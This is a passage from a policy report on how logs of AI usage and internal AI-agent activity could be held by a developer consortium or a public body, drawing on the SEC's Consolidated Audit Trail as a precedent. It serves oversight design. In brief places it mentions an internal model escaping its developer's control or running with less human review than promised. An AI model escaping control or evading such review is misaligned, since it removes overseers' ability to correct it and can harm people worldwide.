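However, the members don't need to see each other's entries. In the hospital example, the operator's staff could do the matching and alert each developer to the suspicious account on its own service without naming the other four. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division, in which developers would share information on risks and safeguards with each other but give details of training and deployment only to government. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its exchanges comply with antitrust law, although those exchanges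 cover far less than a usage log would.

Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. The legal problem therefore looks solvable, but pooling logs on a large scale would be much safer legally with the government's explicit permission.

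### Newcomers and open-weight developers

In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A consortium's founding members could choose a log format that matched their own software and would be expensive for everyone else to adopt. If government buyers then required that format, as Thomas suggests they might for safety standards, it would become a barrier to competition.

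Cost is probably the smaller part of this problem. Thomas would at first include only companies with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and taking part would be a minor expense for a company that spends that much on computing. The larger part is control over the threshold, which Thomas notes incumbents would want to set to their own advantage. He would therefore have the government supervisor set it. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board.

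Open-weight developers face a further difficulty because they publish the trained model for others to download, and whoever runs it has the usage log. Such a developer might have little to contribute, so it would receive little in return under a strict reciprocity rule. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the Standards Authority's first round of assessments. A consortium could reduce the gap by admitting the cloud companies that host these models, but neither it nor any other operator could log what people do with a model on their own machines, where the hospital extortionist could do his most suspicious work.

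### The members' power over the rules

A consortium could also work as its members intended and still be of little use to an overseer. The members might agree to log only metadata, delete it after 30 days and leave out internal use. They could defend each choice on grounds of privacy or cost, so an outsider would struggle to prove bad faith. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A consortium that chooses the fields in a log would have much the same power.

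Self-regulation in finance gives some grounds for worry. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's power over self-regulators in 1975 because experience had exposed gaps in their work. Kahn cites a more recent example from SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that should have qualified. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

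In reply, Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. He would also let the supervisor set a deadline for a new rule and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. He expects members to press for enforcement because each wants its rivals under scrutiny.

The independent majority is less reassuring than it sounds because FINRA already has one, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Rivalry should help when a rule burdens one developer more than another, but it won't help much when they all want the same thing, and every frontier developer has reasons to keep its internal-use logs private. For those logs, the supervisor's power to impose a rule matters most, but the Standards Authority's founders plan to start without a government supervisor. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wants a clear and precise plan for moving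 from voluntary to mandatory rules. Until such a plan exists, a developer that dislikes a rule on internal-use logs could refuse to join.

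## The case for an independent body

A legislature could give a public body the legal power to demand records from every frontier developer, including those that would decline to join a consortium. It could also authorize the body to compare those records and to fine a company or stop a release because of what it finds. The power to demand records could extend to the cloud companies and business customers that hold the rest of the evidence, such as the bank in the mortgage example.

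An independent operator would also make regulators less dependent on developers for evidence. Suppose a regulator suspects that a developer has let an unreleased model run experiments for weeks with less human review than the developer promised. If the developer operates the internal-use log, the regulator has to request the relevant entries, which reveals its suspicion to the developer. The developer's staff then search the log and decide which entries match the request. The developer may already have deleted some of the text under its normal schedule. An outside operator that received entries as the developer's systems wrote them could search its copy without alerting the developer. The developer could still keep entries out of the log, but it would have to do so before knowing what anyone would look for.

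Governments often rely on what companies choose to report about themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

### Three ways to set one up

The simplest form is an agency that runs the system itself. US banks, for example, report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that keeps the reports in its own database and gives law enforcement agencies access. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible if something goes wrong, but the agency has to hire its engineers at government salaries.

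An agency can instead own the system and hire a contractor to run it, as the SEC could do under its plan to take over the CAT. Most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. The government owns them, and universities or companies operate them and employ the scientists. The agency still needs some good engineers of its own to judge the contractor's work. It also has to choose a contractor with no stake in the developers. That would rule out Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the companies best able to run a very large database.

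The third form is a non-profit that a legislature creates by statute, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget, but the board's employees are not civil servants, so it can pay them more. A non-profit has no power to demand records unless the statute grants it, so the legislature would have to specify what the body may collect and what happens to a company that refuses.

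### Which jobs need a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, to determine which parts of AI auditing governments should do themselves. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm was severe and hard to predict, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. For example, public bodies judge the evidence on nuclear cybersecurity themselves, but there are too many kinds of radio device for an agency to test each one.

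They turn this pattern into a procedure for policymakers. If the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, an auditor chosen by the company will do. Otherwise a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. The policymaker then considers who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access needed for the required number of audits.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in testing frontier AI for critical risks, such as those to national security, when the tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

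The nine cases show who audits each industry, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the auditing works. They assumed that a regime is effective when its auditor suits the conditions of the industry. A badly designed regime that had lasted for decades would therefore have counted as evidence just as a good one would.

Extending Stein and colleagues' criteria from auditing to logging suggests fairly clearly that a public operator would suit internal-use logs, because there are few developers, the possible harm is severe, and outsiders can check very little. The criteria are harder to apply to usage logs. Stein and colleagues measure the sensitivity of information by how governments classify documents. Officials with security clearances are a sensible choice to handle classified material, but users' conversations are sensitive partly because people don't want officials to read them.

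### Reports to government

Kolt and colleagues would reserve some details for government, including current and upcoming training runs, the fields in which customers use each model, and usage trends and statistics. Much of this would come from deployment records and summaries of usage logs, although the proposal is for reporting and doesn't include a shared log.

A government recipient would need four things, in their view:

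- security good enough to protect the information
- the technical skill to understand it
- the resources and legal authority to act on it
- enough independence to act impartially

Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need a lot of time and talent to develop this combination. They also suggest splitting the information, so that a cybersecurity agency might receive reports about hacking and a biosecurity agency might receive reports about pathogens. A usage log would be awkward to split this way because one conversation can cover both subjects. An operator could instead keep the log whole and allow each agency to run only certain searches.

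Developers may also produce less information if they know the government will see it. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some companies from testing rigorously, because the results might be used against them in court. A developer could similarly stop saving its models' intermediate reasoning if the rules didn't require it. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

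A government could begin by requesting statistics. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* lists figures to request, such as the volume of requests by industry and region, what people intend to use a model for, and how often applications let it use tools such as a web browser. An agency might learn from these figures that most of a country's lenders depend on the same model. It would not need to store any conversations, but it couldn't find the hospital extortionist from statistics alone.

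Britain's Office for National Statistics offers two precedents for collecting such figures. Payment companies voluntarily supply it with aggregated data, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. The paper warns that voluntary arrangements depend on goodwill, so some companies may supply far more than others. A log operator that relied on goodwill may get the least data from the company that most needs watching.

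*AI Model Registries* (2024) judged that governments might find it difficult at that stage to monitor deployed AI systems directly, and proposed a model registry as a more mature starting point. A registry would suit deployment records better than usage logs.

### Legal access without a central store

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants strong federal powers but would leave the underlying records with the developers. In its 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and proposes clear statutory rules. The rules would apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

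Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its own AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI adapts this schedule from listed companies' reports to the SEC. An examiner could audit the main figures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the AI's outputs that a person reviewed. The developer would also have to report whether reviewers could intervene before anyone used an output, and whether there were too many outputs for them to assess properly.

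California's SB 53 requires summaries of a company's conclusions about internal risk, whereas these filings would contain measurements. A developer would need something close to an internal-use log to produce them. If the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the records behind it or send in a government-accredited private verifier. A developer that knowingly made false statements or failed to keep the required records would face penalties. ARI also wants a dedicated government team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks.

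Much of the case for an independent body is therefore a case for legal powers, which a regulator can have without holding the logs. Storing the logs outside the companies still makes it easier to search several companies' records at once, and without their knowledge. For internal use, where investigators will rarely need to match entries across developers, a resident team with the right to search the log directly might do nearly as well. Such a team would be less effective against the hospital extortionist, unless teams at different developers could combine their findings.

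### Records held by cloud providers

A public body could also demand records from cloud providers, which would give it some evidence that the developer didn't write. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records for regulators and use them to check what AI developers report. A provider can estimate from its bills how much computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the rental time, and the fraction of full speed that the chips typically achieve. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days at 40% of full speed.

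Other measurements, such as network traffic and power use, can help the provider distinguish training a model from running it for users. But without the customer's code and data, the provider can't currently verify what the customer trained the model on or whether they ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

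A regulator could extend this method to internal-use logs. If a developer's logs and training records accounted for only half of the computing on its rental bills, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the rest, though the bills alone would not show how it was used.

Cloud providers have access to much more when they host the model as well as rent out the chips. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* gives the example of Mistral, a French developer whose Mistral Large model runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft processes the users' requests, so it could keep a usage log. Such logs would be especially useful for open-weight models. But customers often expect a host to keep their data private, and a provider that began saving conversations for a regulator would have to change its terms with them.

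Many of these providers are also close to the developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such close relationships have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress in AI. They suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies using their own chips could keep records too, but the developer would then again be producing the evidence used to oversee it.

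A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it, much as money launderers break up deposits to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. A public body that collected records from all the providers could combine them to see the developer's total work.

In the United States, this would probably need a new law. Heim and colleagues based their American example on a 2023 executive order under which cloud providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, the government had little authority to use cloud providers to oversee American developers.

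### Staff and budgets

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress eventually require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, would do the evaluation. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

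*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving evaluators a limited extension when they run late, instead of letting the model be released automatically.

Understaffing would affect a log operator differently from an evaluator. An evaluation that finishes after a model's release has missed its main purpose, but investigators can read a log later, for as long as the operator keeps it. An operator with too few analysts could therefore still help explain a disaster, though it would be much less likely to prevent one.

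Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Some audits might need up to a dozen people to examine a single threat. They scaled these numbers from other industries and call them a first, simplistic estimate. The figures cover only auditing, so the body would need additional engineers to run a database.

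Khan is more optimistic about the scale of the task, arguing that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Khan assumes a budget of about $100 million a year, the figure in a draft House bill, and expects that at that level it would be harder to get enough experts and secure facilities for classified work than enough computing power.

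CAISI has about a tenth of that. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for ten. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

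Congress has considered giving it more. In June, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that amount was not enough. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

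The US government also has AI expertise at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications. The NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing of models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It has long experience of storing secret data on a vast scale. But an operator has to persuade users and foreign governments that it won't misuse their conversations, and an intelligence agency would struggle to do that.

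Britain's AI Security Institute, a similar institution run as a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, has about eight times CAISSI's budget. In October 2026, the government promised it a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and began doing so under voluntary agreements with the developers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests extending such agreements to cover data from models already in use. That could give the institute some experience with usage records before Parliament decides whether to make companies supply them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

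Both bodies specialise in testing models. Running a database that takes in records every day, answers urgent searches and withstands attack would be a different kind of work.

### Developers that serve many countries

It is fairly clear which government should oversee the CAT, but frontier developers serve customers almost everywhere. Suppose the bank in the mortgage example is German, the developer is American and the model runs in an Irish data centre. Each country has some claim to the record of the conversation.

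| Who holds the usage log | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A body in the developer's country | It can search all of the developer's traffic together | Foreign users' conversations go to a government they didn't elect |
| A body in each user's country | Local privacy law applies to local users | No single body can follow a user or an agent across borders |
| The developer, with each government making requests | Nobody has to send conversations abroad in bulk | Governments may make contradictory demands |

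An American body that held the whole log would probably conflict with European privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues expect similar trouble if the US requires cloud providers to report on foreign customers, and those reports would contain much less personal information than a usage log.

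Even if the German records are kept in Germany, a foreign government may still be able to demand access to them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a US provider controls even when it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence work when told to. A developer could therefore receive an order from one government that another government's law forbids it to obey. Handing the log to a local body that the developer doesn't control would reduce this risk, but it would require building such a body in every country that wanted one.

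For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud provider report to the customer's government, which would then exchange some information with the United States. If usage logs were handled this way, a German body would hold or examine the bank's records and answer American requests on terms the two governments agreed beforehand. Heim and colleagues also suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates countries' rules against money laundering. But they acknowledge that some governments may prefer light rules to attract AI companies.

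Deployment records would cause fewer disputes, since a developer could file the same short entry with several governments. Internal-use logs also contain few foreign users' conversations, so a body in the developer's own country is the obvious one to hold them. But people elsewhere could suffer if an internal model escaped the company's control or helped someone attack foreign computers. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so other governments would need an agreement with the US or Chinese government to find out what those logs contained.

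## Whether a shared system can be built on time

A consortium or an independent body would have to build a system before it could collect its first record. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows how long that can take. The stock exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on July 15, 2024 that they had fully implemented the CAT, 14 years after the market crash that prompted it. But some of the delay came from features that an AI log could do without, and regulators were using the CAT's data years before it was complete.

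### The flash crash

US regulators already had two audit trails in 2010. A 1996 settlement produced OATS, FINRA's record of orders in Nasdaq-listed shares. According to the SEC, a settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS), which recorded orders, quotations and trades on their markets. In 2010, OATS did not yet cover every listed share, and the New York Stock Exchange had its own audit trail rules.

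On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss before the market closed. To explain this "flash crash," investigators needed to know who had placed which orders, and in what sequence, across all the exchanges. They had no consolidated order data ready to use, as SEC chairman Gary Gensler recalled in *Statement on CAT Funding*. They had to gather records from many sources, translate them into one format and match entries that often had no identifier in common. Clocks were also a problem, because if two firms' clocks differed by a second, nobody could tell from the records which firm had sold first. The SEC and the futures regulator published their explanation nearly five months after the crash.

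The SEC proposed a remedy much faster, on May 26, 2010, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule required the SROs to design the CAT together, give each account holder a code that stayed the same at every broker, and synchronise the industry's clocks, but it let them choose the reporting format.

### Nearly seven years to choose a builder

The SROs asked for bids in February 2013 and received 31. They submitted their joint plan in September 2014, replaced it in February 2015 and amended it in January 2016, and the SEC approved it on November 15, 2016. In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys Technologies to build the system. According to WatersTechnology's *CAT Constructor*, bidding had lasted so long that one of the three finalists had a new owner and the other two had new chief executives.

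FINRA had been the favourite because it already ran OATS, and brokers could have kept many of their existing connections. People involved in the selection told WatersTechnology that FINRA wanted all the SROs to share liability if hackers broke into the database, and that the others refused. Thesys, then the technology arm of a high-frequency trading firm, had built a market analysis tool for the SEC, but that tool used existing data feeds. For the CAT, Thesys would have to collect reports from an entire industry.

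Thesys signed its contract on April 6, 2017, about seven months before the SROs were due to start reporting. The table compares the original deadlines with what happened.

| Step | Deadline under the 2016 plan | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| SROs start reporting | November 15, 2017 | November 15, 2018, without working links or search tools |
| Large brokers start reporting | November 15, 2018 | June 22, 2020 for shares and July 20, 2020 for options |
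| Brokers report customer information | October 15, 2018 | May 31, 2024 |

The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes the early failures in detail. In the summer of 2017 the SROs were still assuring the SEC that they would start on time. On November 13, two days before the deadline, they asked for an extra year for themselves and 17 more months for the brokers. SEC chairman Jay Clayton refused to support the extension, and the deadline passed without any reports. Thesys also published the final reporting format for brokers eleven months late, in October 2018, and the brokers could not finish their own software without it.

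In May 2018 the SEC's staff demanded a master plan. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018) reports that the SROs responded by moving the start of reporting to November 2019 for large brokers and to November 2022 for small brokers, the latter three years later than originally planned. Large brokers would report only share orders at first.

The SROs began sending huge numbers of records in November 2018, but the system could do very little of what the SEC required. It could not yet connect the steps of an order, and regulators could not search it properly. Thesys was supposed to add the missing functions by the end of March 2019, but the SROs dropped the company on February 1. On February 26 they chose FINRA to replace it, with FINRA abstaining from the vote.

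### How FINRA phased in the brokers

FINRA inherited a reporting format that brokers were already building to. CAT NMS, the SROs' joint company, told brokers in its *Industry Update on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2019) that the new contractor would keep the format, so they should carry on. The first brokers were due to start reporting on shares in April 2020. The SEC allowed a two-month delay because of COVID-19, which moved the start to June, still only 16 months after FINRA took over.

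The briefing also set out a sensible way to phase in the checks. Brokers would send all their data from the first day, including the identifiers needed to link orders. At first the system would reject only basic errors, such as an invalid stock symbol. A few months later it would start testing whether a firm's own records linked together, and after that whether they linked to the records of other firms and exchanges. Brokers could begin reporting before every link worked, and nobody would have to add identifiers to old records.

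In May 2020 the SEC (2020) added a financial penalty for further delay. It set four target dates:

- By July 31, 2020, brokers would begin reporting shares and simple options trades.
- By the end of 2020, regulators would be able to follow share orders through the market and search them.
- By the end of 2021, the full transaction database would work and OATS reporting would stop.
- By the end of 2022, the SROs would finish everything, including customer information.

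The SROs expected to recover part of the CAT's cost from brokers, and the penalty reduced how much they could recover. According to the Federal Register (2020), if they missed any of the last three dates, they would immediately lose a quarter of the fees connected with that stage. They would lose another quarter for every further 90 days of delay, so after about nine months they could recover none of those fees. The SROs also had to publish quarterly progress reports and submit them to each exchange's chief executive or an equally senior officer. Any SRO that did not vote to approve a report had to explain why publicly.

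The penalty's effect is hard to judge. The rule took effect on June 22, 2020, the day brokers were due to start reporting shares, so it cannot explain why they started then. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, four months before the third deadline, but the SROs finished the whole system 18 months after the fourth. FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Additional Time to Resolve CAT Compliance Implementation Issues* explains that the SEC had by then given them more time to fix several problems, on condition that they complied by July 31, 2024 or found a cheaper solution. They met that deadline two weeks early.

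A consortium of AI developers would need a different penalty. The SROs hoped to pass costs on to brokers and could lose the chance to do so. AI developers would pay for their own system, so delay would save them money unless a regulator could fine them or withhold something they wanted.

### How much of the delay came from joint ownership

Of the 14 years, the SEC spent a little over two writing the rule. The SROs and the SEC then took more than four years to agree on a plan. Choosing Thesys, working with it and replacing it took another two years and three months, and the work continued under FINRA for the remaining five years and five months.

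Joint ownership can't explain the first period, because the SEC wrote the rule alone. An independent AI log would probably need a new law or rule too, and might take just as long at this stage. Joint ownership may explain only part of the second period. The SROs took about two years to submit a plan, then about two more to revise it while the SEC reviewed it.

Joint ownership did its clearest damage in 2017 and early 2018. WatersTechnology's *CAT’s Tale*, based on interviews with dozens of insiders and experts, reports that the SROs disbanded their working groups after appointing Thesys. For months the company had little direction beyond loosely organised calls and meetings, while its owners kept changing the design. Nearly two dozen people had to agree on a chief information security officer, and they rejected one candidate after another. The project improved in mid-2018, when the SROs restored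 the working groups and made named people responsible for parts of the work. It improved under the same owners, so better management could evidently solve some of the problem.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and some had worked for companies with reputations to protect. But Clayton gave the Senate a similar account in December 2018, blaming the slow progress largely on the SROs' governance and project management. The SEC had its own reasons to blame the SROs, and WatersTechnology also criticises the agency for approving repeated delays during the bidding.

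Some of the owners may not have wanted the system very much. One person involved in choosing the contractor recalled colleagues asking whether anyone who could choose their own auditor would choose a capable one. This is only gossip, but an AI consortium would face the same suspicion if its log fell behind schedule.

Scope probably explains more of the delay after 2021. OATS had never covered options, whereas the CAT had to follow both shares and options through thousands of firms and identify the customer behind each order. Customer information came last, almost two years after the July 2022 date in the SROs' own 2020 timetable, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Q2 & Q3 2024 Quarterly Progress Report* (2024). In February 2025, less than nine months after brokers began full reporting, the SEC exempted the SROs from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. The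 2026 amendment let them delete what they had already collected. The CAT still uses customer codes, so not all the work was wasted, but the SROs had spent years on personal data that the SEC then decided the system did not need.

Security concerns were a major reason for that decision, and they had slowed the project from early on. In 2017 hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax, and the SEC disclosed that its own system for company filings had been hacked in 2016. Members of Congress urged the SEC to delay the CAT, and the SROs decided that work could not proceed without a security chief. Thesys announced one in February 2018, and his security plan was approved in May. In August 2020, while FINRA was phasing in the brokers, the SEC proposed more protections, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Officials Offer Update on the Consolidated Audit Trail*. A pooled log of people's conversations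 with AI models would be at least as attractive to thieves, so any operator should expect similar interruptions.

Thesys made mistakes of its own. Its bid was reportedly half the price of the most expensive ones or less, and several sources thought it had underestimated the work. People close to the SROs said it later asked for more money, while people close to Thesys complained that the SROs paid late. But the SROs had chosen Thesys and were responsible for managing it. A government agency can also choose badly. HealthCare.gov, which contractors built for a federal agency, failed for most users when it opened in October 2013.

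### What regulators got from it

In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell shares for more than they are worth places large buy orders that he doesn't intend to complete. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and he sells to them and cancels his orders. The older electronic blue sheets would show an ordinary sale. The CAT also shows the orders he cancelled, and his customer code can reveal whether he placed them through a different broker. The SEC says regulators use this information to investigate spoofing and a similar practice called layering, although it does not identify particular cases.

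Gensler gave more specific examples in September 2023. SEC staff had used CAT data for their report on the frenzied trading in shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, in early 2021. They had also used it to analyse insider trading. He cited a case in which the SEC accused a financial professional and an associate of a $47 million front-running scheme, in which they traded ahead of large orders they knew were coming. The CAT had also helped with several proposed rules.

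The GameStop report came out in October 2021 and the front-running charges in December 2022, both well before the SROs finished the system. The 14-year figure therefore overstates how long regulators waited for something useful. FINRA was also confident enough in the CAT to switch off OATS almost three years before the SROs declared the CAT complete.

Gensler was then asking his fellow commissioners to approve the CAT's funding, and he did not say whether the staff could have managed with older records. The SEC has since become less certain about the CAT, and in April 2026 it asked the public whether the system was necessary and whether a different audit trail should replace it.

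### What an AI log could deliver in its first year

Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model every 110 days or so. At that rate, developers would release about 47 major models in a period as long as the one between the flash crash and the CAT's completion. If work on a shared AI log had begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and taken as long, it would be finished in early 2037. Even FINRA's 16 months would span four or five major releases. If an operator spent years perfecting a format for chatbot conversations, most of the important activity could easily have moved to agents working inside the companies before the format was ready.

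An AI operator would have some advantages over the SROs. It would start with a handful of frontier developers instead of thousands of brokers, and it could postpone the hardest work. Deployment records don't require the operator to identify users or follow a request between companies. They could be short enough to fit on a form, for example:

- the version of the model and a permanent identifier for it
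- the date it went into service, and whether customers or only the developer's own staff and agents can use it
- the tools and computer systems it can reach
- the safeguards in place, and who approved them

The developer would file an update when any of these changed. As with the CAT's linking fields, it would make sense to require the identifier from the first day, even if no system yet existed to match it with usage logs.

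The work each operator could start within a year depends mainly on what already exists. Developers could move fastest, because they already generate usage logs. To comply with a six-month retention rule for usage and internal-use logs, they would mostly have to buy storage, change their deletion settings and renegotiate some contracts. The 2025 court order against OpenAI showed that a developer can make such a change quickly. Developers whose internal-use logs are incomplete would need longer, because they would first have to start recording the missing information.

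A consortium could plausibly agree on a common format for deployment records within a year, and perhaps exchange lists of banned accounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need far fewer parties to agree than the SROs did, and the Frontier Model Forum already gives them a way to exchange information. It would help to put one person in charge from the start. A pooled usage log within a year looks unrealistic, because the companies would first have to settle how to code users' identities, who would be liable for a breach and what antitrust law allows.

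An independent body could receive the same deployment forms with a small staff and a fairly simple database. The obstacle is legal authority. In the United States, the House committee's bill on CAISSI mainly covers the center's existence and budget, so a federal registry that opened within a year would probably have to be voluntary. California might be quicker, since its Office of Emergency Services already receives developers' summaries of internal-use risk, and legislators could add a deployment form to those filings. For internal use, either government could also ask for a few regular measurements, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research. A live copy of the internal-use logs would take much longer, because the agency would need security developers trusted and engineers who could understand the data.

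These first steps are compatible. A retention rule would be especially useful while legislators debate who should be the permanent operator, because it would require developers to keep conversations that nobody could recover once deleted. The eventual operator could then load the saved logs into its own system.

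## Who controls the operator and whose interests it serves

An operator keeps making decisions after its system opens, such as whether to drop a field from the records, refuse a search, or renew the contract of the company that runs the computers. Only the SROs vote on such decisions at the CAT. Brokers have complained about this for years, and FINRA, itself an SRO, objects to how the plan divides the votes.

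### Who owns the CAT and who votes

The SROs own the CAT in equal shares, so a small exchange that opened last year owns as much of it as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) does. According to the SEC, the SROs moved the project into a new company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC, in August 2019. Each SRO also has one vote on the Operating Committee, which usually meets every two weeks and makes most of the company's decisions, including the choice of plan processor. An SRO can appoint anyone to cast its vote, and one person can vote for several exchanges with the same parent company.

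Brokers sit on an Advisory Committee, which has no vote. Its members can attend meetings, receive information about how the database is running and give their opinions. But the SROs can exclude them from a meeting by a majority vote and withhold information they reasonably consider confidential. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that the Operating Committee can ignore the advisers' recommendations and has done so.

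The SEC has no vote either. It influences the CAT by writing the rule that requires it and by approving or rejecting changes to the SROs' plan.

In April 2026 there were 27 SROs. A few companies own many of them, because an exchange company often runs several exchanges with different fees and trading rules.

| Owner | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| NYSE | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| FINRA and five unaffiliated exchanges | 6 |

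Ordinary decisions need a majority (14 votes), and some decisions need two-thirds (18 votes). Both thresholds count everyone entitled to vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. FINRA complained to the SEC in October 2025 that four exchange groups hold 21 of the 27 votes. Any three of those groups have at least 15 votes and can pass an ordinary decision on their own. All four together can pass any decision. The other six SROs have only six votes, and they would need ten to block even a two-thirds decision.

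FINRA regulates the brokers that report to the CAT, yet it has one vote and Cboe has six. FINRA argues that the large exchange groups can use their votes to impose costs on other SROs. The groups compete, so they won't always vote together. They are most likely to agree when a decision would move costs from exchanges to somebody else.

A group also gains a vote whenever it opens another exchange, even if its share of trading stays the same. By late November, Legis1 counted 29 exchanges and associations in the CAT, which would raise the thresholds to 15 and 20.

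The SEC asked in April whether each group should have a single vote, as Citadel had recommended. The 27 SROs would then have ten votes in total, and the four groups would hold four of them. The groups would need two more SROs to pass an ordinary decision and three more for a two-thirds decision. The SROs' separate plan for publishing stock prices already works roughly this way, but it gives a second vote to any group with more than 15% of trading over a sustained period. If the CAT had the same exception and three of the four groups qualified, the four groups would hold seven of 13 votes, a bare majority again.

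### Why brokers can't have a vote

The SEC has tried to give outsiders a vote before. In 2020 it ordered the SROs to write a new plan for publishing stock prices, and it wanted representatives of investors, brokers and other data users to have votes on the plan's operating committee. Nasdaq and other exchanges sued.

In *Nasdaq v. SEC* (2022), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the exchanges on this point. It held that Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC require SROs to act jointly, doesn't let the SEC put anyone else on the committee as a voting member. The SEC can still group the exchanges' votes, as it did in the version of the price plan it approved in November 2024. But it can't give brokers a vote at the CAT while the CAT remains a joint plan under Section 11A.

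The case depended on the wording of one statute, so it would not bind an AI consortium. Developers who set one up voluntarily could give board seats to whomever they liked. But if a law required developers to run a log together and left the details to a regulator, a developer that wanted outsiders off the board could argue, as Nasdaq did, that the legislature had mentioned only developers. Legislators could avoid this by writing the outside seats into the law.

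### Conflicts of interest at the CAT

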